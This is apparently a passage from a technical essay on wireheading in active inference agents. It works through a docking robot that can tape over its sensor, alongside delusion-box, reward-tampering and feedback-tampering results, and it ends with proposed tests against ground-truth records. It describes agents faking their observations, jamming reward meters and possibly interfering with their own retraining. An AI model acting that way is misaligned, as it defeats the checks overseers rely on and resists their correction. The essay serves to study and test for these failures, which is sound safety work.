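In the last row, the model does not represent tape and treats each green reading as evidence of docking. A robot that starts out 10 per cent sure it is docked would be 91 per cent sure after three green readings and 98 per cent sure after four. If it learns its transition table from these beliefs, it will come to predict that taping leads to being docked. With a predicted probability of 0.95, the risk is zero and only the ambiguity of the ordinary light remains, so taping again scores best.

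A robot with a camera could hold a photograph of the goal in front of the lens. The photograph would match a goal image perfectly, whereas a slightly brighter room lowered the correctly docked robot's score by about 46 nats. An encoder given the photograph would also produce the latent state that the designer stored as the goal.

### The delusion box

Researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement process, which makes it a special case of reward hacking.

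In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau used an imaginary device to analyse the problem. The device, called the delusion box, sits between the environment and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent can send the box a program that replaces its next observation with any other. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

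An agent that maximises reward uses the box to set its reward reading to the maximum of 1. If it could earn an average reward of r without the box, it starts using the box no later than when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 81 per cent for an r of 0.76. An agent with a goal defined over observations uses the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

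An active inference agent with preferred observations resembles both the goal-seeking agent and the knowledge-seeking one. "Go" gives the docking robot 0.191 nats of information and "tape" gives it none, but "tape" scores 0.707 nats higher in expected log preference. Information gain would keep the robot from taping only if its preference for green were below 0.69.

This casts doubt on the claim in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) that minimising surprise gives an agent a "natural" risk aversion and makes it robust when conditions change. The paper's reason is that such agents maintain a stable, predictable model of the world and act to resolve unexpected observations. But of the robot's three policies, taping produces the most predictable observations, and Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box because that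 also makes its observations predictable.

### What the model must represent

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model instead of from its observations. This is the same change as moving from preferred observations to preferred internal states.

In one of his examples, the agent observes a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matches the variable. By watching the variable, it can be right 87.5 per cent of the time. If it used a delusion box to replace its observations, it would be right only half the time, so it doesn't use the box. In a second example, the agent must match a variable that it never observes and has to infer from two others, and it doesn't use the box there either.

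Both of Hibbard's tasks require the agent to keep observing. He notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would not value further observations. The docking robot makes only one decision, so it has no later use for its sensor either, which is why "tape" can score better than "stay". His examples therefore show that preferred states can prevent self-delusion, but not that they always will.

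*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) identifies conditions under which Hibbard's approach works. In its example, an agent on a grid is meant to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. An agent that maximises this reward would fill its view with fakes and then walk to the goal area.

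If the reward depends on the agent's beliefs instead, it can encourage the agent to move real diamonds, provided that the beliefs represent progress on the task and the reward function interprets them correctly. The first condition can hold here because the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later. Training a model to predict future observations therefore favors keeping track of the real diamonds.

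The docking robot's model therefore needs separate variables for whether the robot is docked and whether the sensor is taped. Taping the sensor must change only the second variable, and a green reading from a taped sensor must not count as evidence of docking. The preference must apply to the docking variable. Hibbard acknowledges that a designer's description of the goal may not match anything in a learned model.

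The training data should also include runs in which the tape comes off again. An undocked robot will then see red 80 per cent of the time, and the model can predict this only if it has kept track of the robot's position. If the tape is permanent and the robot has no other sensor, no future observation depends on docking, so representing it would not improve the model's predictions. Recordings of ordinary driving are unlikely to include covered lenses.

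Torresan and colleagues likewise say that, in active inference, minimising risk leads the agent to its goal only to the extent that its beliefs reflect where it will actually be. Hibbard replies to this type of concern on a web page, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, arguing that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true, but planning makes some errors matter more than others. Because the agent chooses the policy with the best score, errors that make a bad policy look good are especially likely to affect its choice.

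Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The docking robot's designer could similarly give a green light a low preference if the robot has touched the sensor, but anticipating every form of tampering is difficult. Rewarding only one correct sequence of actions avoids this problem, but it would usually be easier to program that sequence directly.

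### Tampering with rewards and learned preferences

A separate reward channel can make tampering more attractive. If the robot prefers the green light and also relies on it for information, it loses that information by taping the sensor. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. Suppose the robot has the error-free reward meter from earlier and can jam it at 1 while staying where it is. Jamming scores 0.10 nats better than "go" if it also disables the light sensor, and 0.20 nats better if the light sensor keeps working.

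Learning the preference from experience doesn't remove the problem. The robot that counts lights starts with a flat preference, under which "tape" scores 0.693 and "go" 0.502, so it drives to the charger. After two green lights, its preference for green rises to 0.75. "Tape" then scores 0.288 and "go" 0.360, so the robot covers its sensor, and each green reading that follows strengthens the preference.

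Copying an expert's observations is no safer. The robot learns a 0.76 preference for green from an expert who always chooses "go". With that preference, "go" scores 0.360 and "tape" scores 0.274. The expert never taped the sensor, but the robot can't learn to avoid taping it from the recorded lights alone.

Agents such as R-AIF and MYOE, which also learn preferences from their own successful episodes, depend on the signal that identifies success. If that signal came from the robot's light sensor, a run with a taped sensor would count as successful, and training would make its states more preferred. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent influences the data that train its reward function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) classifies both subverting reward and subverting evidence as wireheading. As one remedy, Everitt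 and colleagues discuss using the reward function that would have resulted if a known safe policy had chosen the actions. A designer could approximate this by updating preferences only from runs that an expert controlled.

No published experiment appears to let an active inference agent tamper with its own sensors. The closest work is a forum post, *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, which connects the problem to agents with fixed preferences over observations. In its example, a student applies to a university that is easy to get into because guaranteed acceptance will make her feel successful. If she also worries that a friend will think less of her for it, she may apply to a better one.

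A second preference can help the docking robot in a similar way. Suppose the robot also measures its charging current, with readings that are right 95 per cent of the time, and prefers a "charging" reading with probability 0.95. "Go" then beats "tape" by more than a nat. This works only if the robot cannot tamper with both sensors.

### A test procedure

The case that active inference agents will tamper with their sensors rests on theory and small calculations. Even for other kinds of agent, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes the empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited. A designer therefore has to test each agent against a record of the true state that the agent cannot alter, such as the simulator's position data or the charger's log of the current it delivers.

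The designer calculates the log preference for scenes not in the training data, including some where the goal was reached and some where it wasn't. The scenes where it wasn't reached should include near misses, such as a robot parked beside the charger, and tampered views, such as a photograph of the goal. The preference fails the test if any of these scenes scores as well as those where the goal was reached. The highest score among them matters more than the average, because the planner will search for the scene that produces it. The preference for a green light ranks a docked robot above an undocked one in 72 per cent of random pairs, ties them in 26 per cent and reverses them in 2 per cent. It never ranks the pair correctly if the undocked robot's sensor is taped.

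The designer changes the lighting and background of each scene without changing whether it shows the goal. The agent fails the test if these changes move the score by more than the usual gap between goal and non-goal scenes, as happened with the goal image. The score may also stay the same when it should change, so the designer should change only the colour of the charger's light and check that the score responds. If an agent extracts a quantity from the image, as in JAXbounce, the designer should test the extractor separately.

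**A simulation can offer the agent an action that alters its sensors.** *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised reinforcement learning agents, does this with a grid-world tile that lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶. A simulator for the docking robot could offer it tape or a photograph to apply and remove.

An agent that uses the tape a few times has not necessarily failed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) explains that past data may fit both a model in which tampering earns reward and one in which it does not, so a Bayesian agent can benefit from trying it to find out which is right. The agent fails if it keeps tampering after it has had a chance to learn what the action does, or if its model predicts that tampering achieves the goal. The designer should also score the action directly, since an agent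 may avoid it only because its planner never considered it. Blocking the charger is another useful variation, because the state-preferring robot tapes its sensor only when "go" is unavailable or very unlikely to work.

Retraining an encoder can change what a stored latent goal means, so the designer should score the same held-out scenes after every round. The test fails if their ranking changes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that represent the same 90 per cent confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). With a stored preference of (0.95, 0.05), the risk is 0.02 nats for the first model and 2.376 nats for the second. They add that an agent that considers its future models may have a reason to prevent such changes, so the designer should also check that the agent does not interfere with retraining.

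**One test is to vary the precision γ.** If the preference and the model are right, a higher γ should make the agent reach the goal more often. The table shows how often the robot is really docked when it can choose among "go", "stay" and "tape".

| | Precision 1 | Precision 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Green light preferred | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Docked preferred, model knows what tape does | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Docked preferred, model mistakes tape for docking | 0.41 | 0.21 |

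If the success rate falls as precision rises, the test has failed, which shows that the agent was reaching the goal at low precision partly because it chose at random. The designer should also vary the strength of the preference, because the robot that prefers green lights tapes its sensor only when that preference exceeds 0.69.

The designer reruns the tampering test **without the information-gain term**, scoring policies by log preference alone. With a preference of 0.65 for green, the complete score favours "go" by 0.04 nats, but log preference alone favours "tape" by 0.15 nats. An agent that switches to tampering fails the test, because only information gain was preventing it, and information gain shrinks as the agent learns. If the agent instead stops tampering when the term is removed, it was probably experimenting, which may be harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine.

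### The missing comparison

These tests can reveal faults in a particular agent, but they cannot show which method of specifying preferences generally works best with images. That would require comparing all four methods on the same high-dimensional task. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues left the trade-offs between state, observation and reward preferences to future work. It is unclear whether anyone has made the full comparison since.

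Existing experiments cover only parts of this test. Mazzaglia and colleagues compared goal images with rewards, and Nguyen and colleagues compared agents that learn their preferences with reward-based agents.

A fair comparison would give every agent the same world model, planner and training data, and would count the demonstrations, labels and reward signals that each method needs. It should also give the agents an opportunity to tamper and measure success by the true state of the environment. If it measured success through the agent's own sensors, the robot with the taped sensor would get a perfect score.
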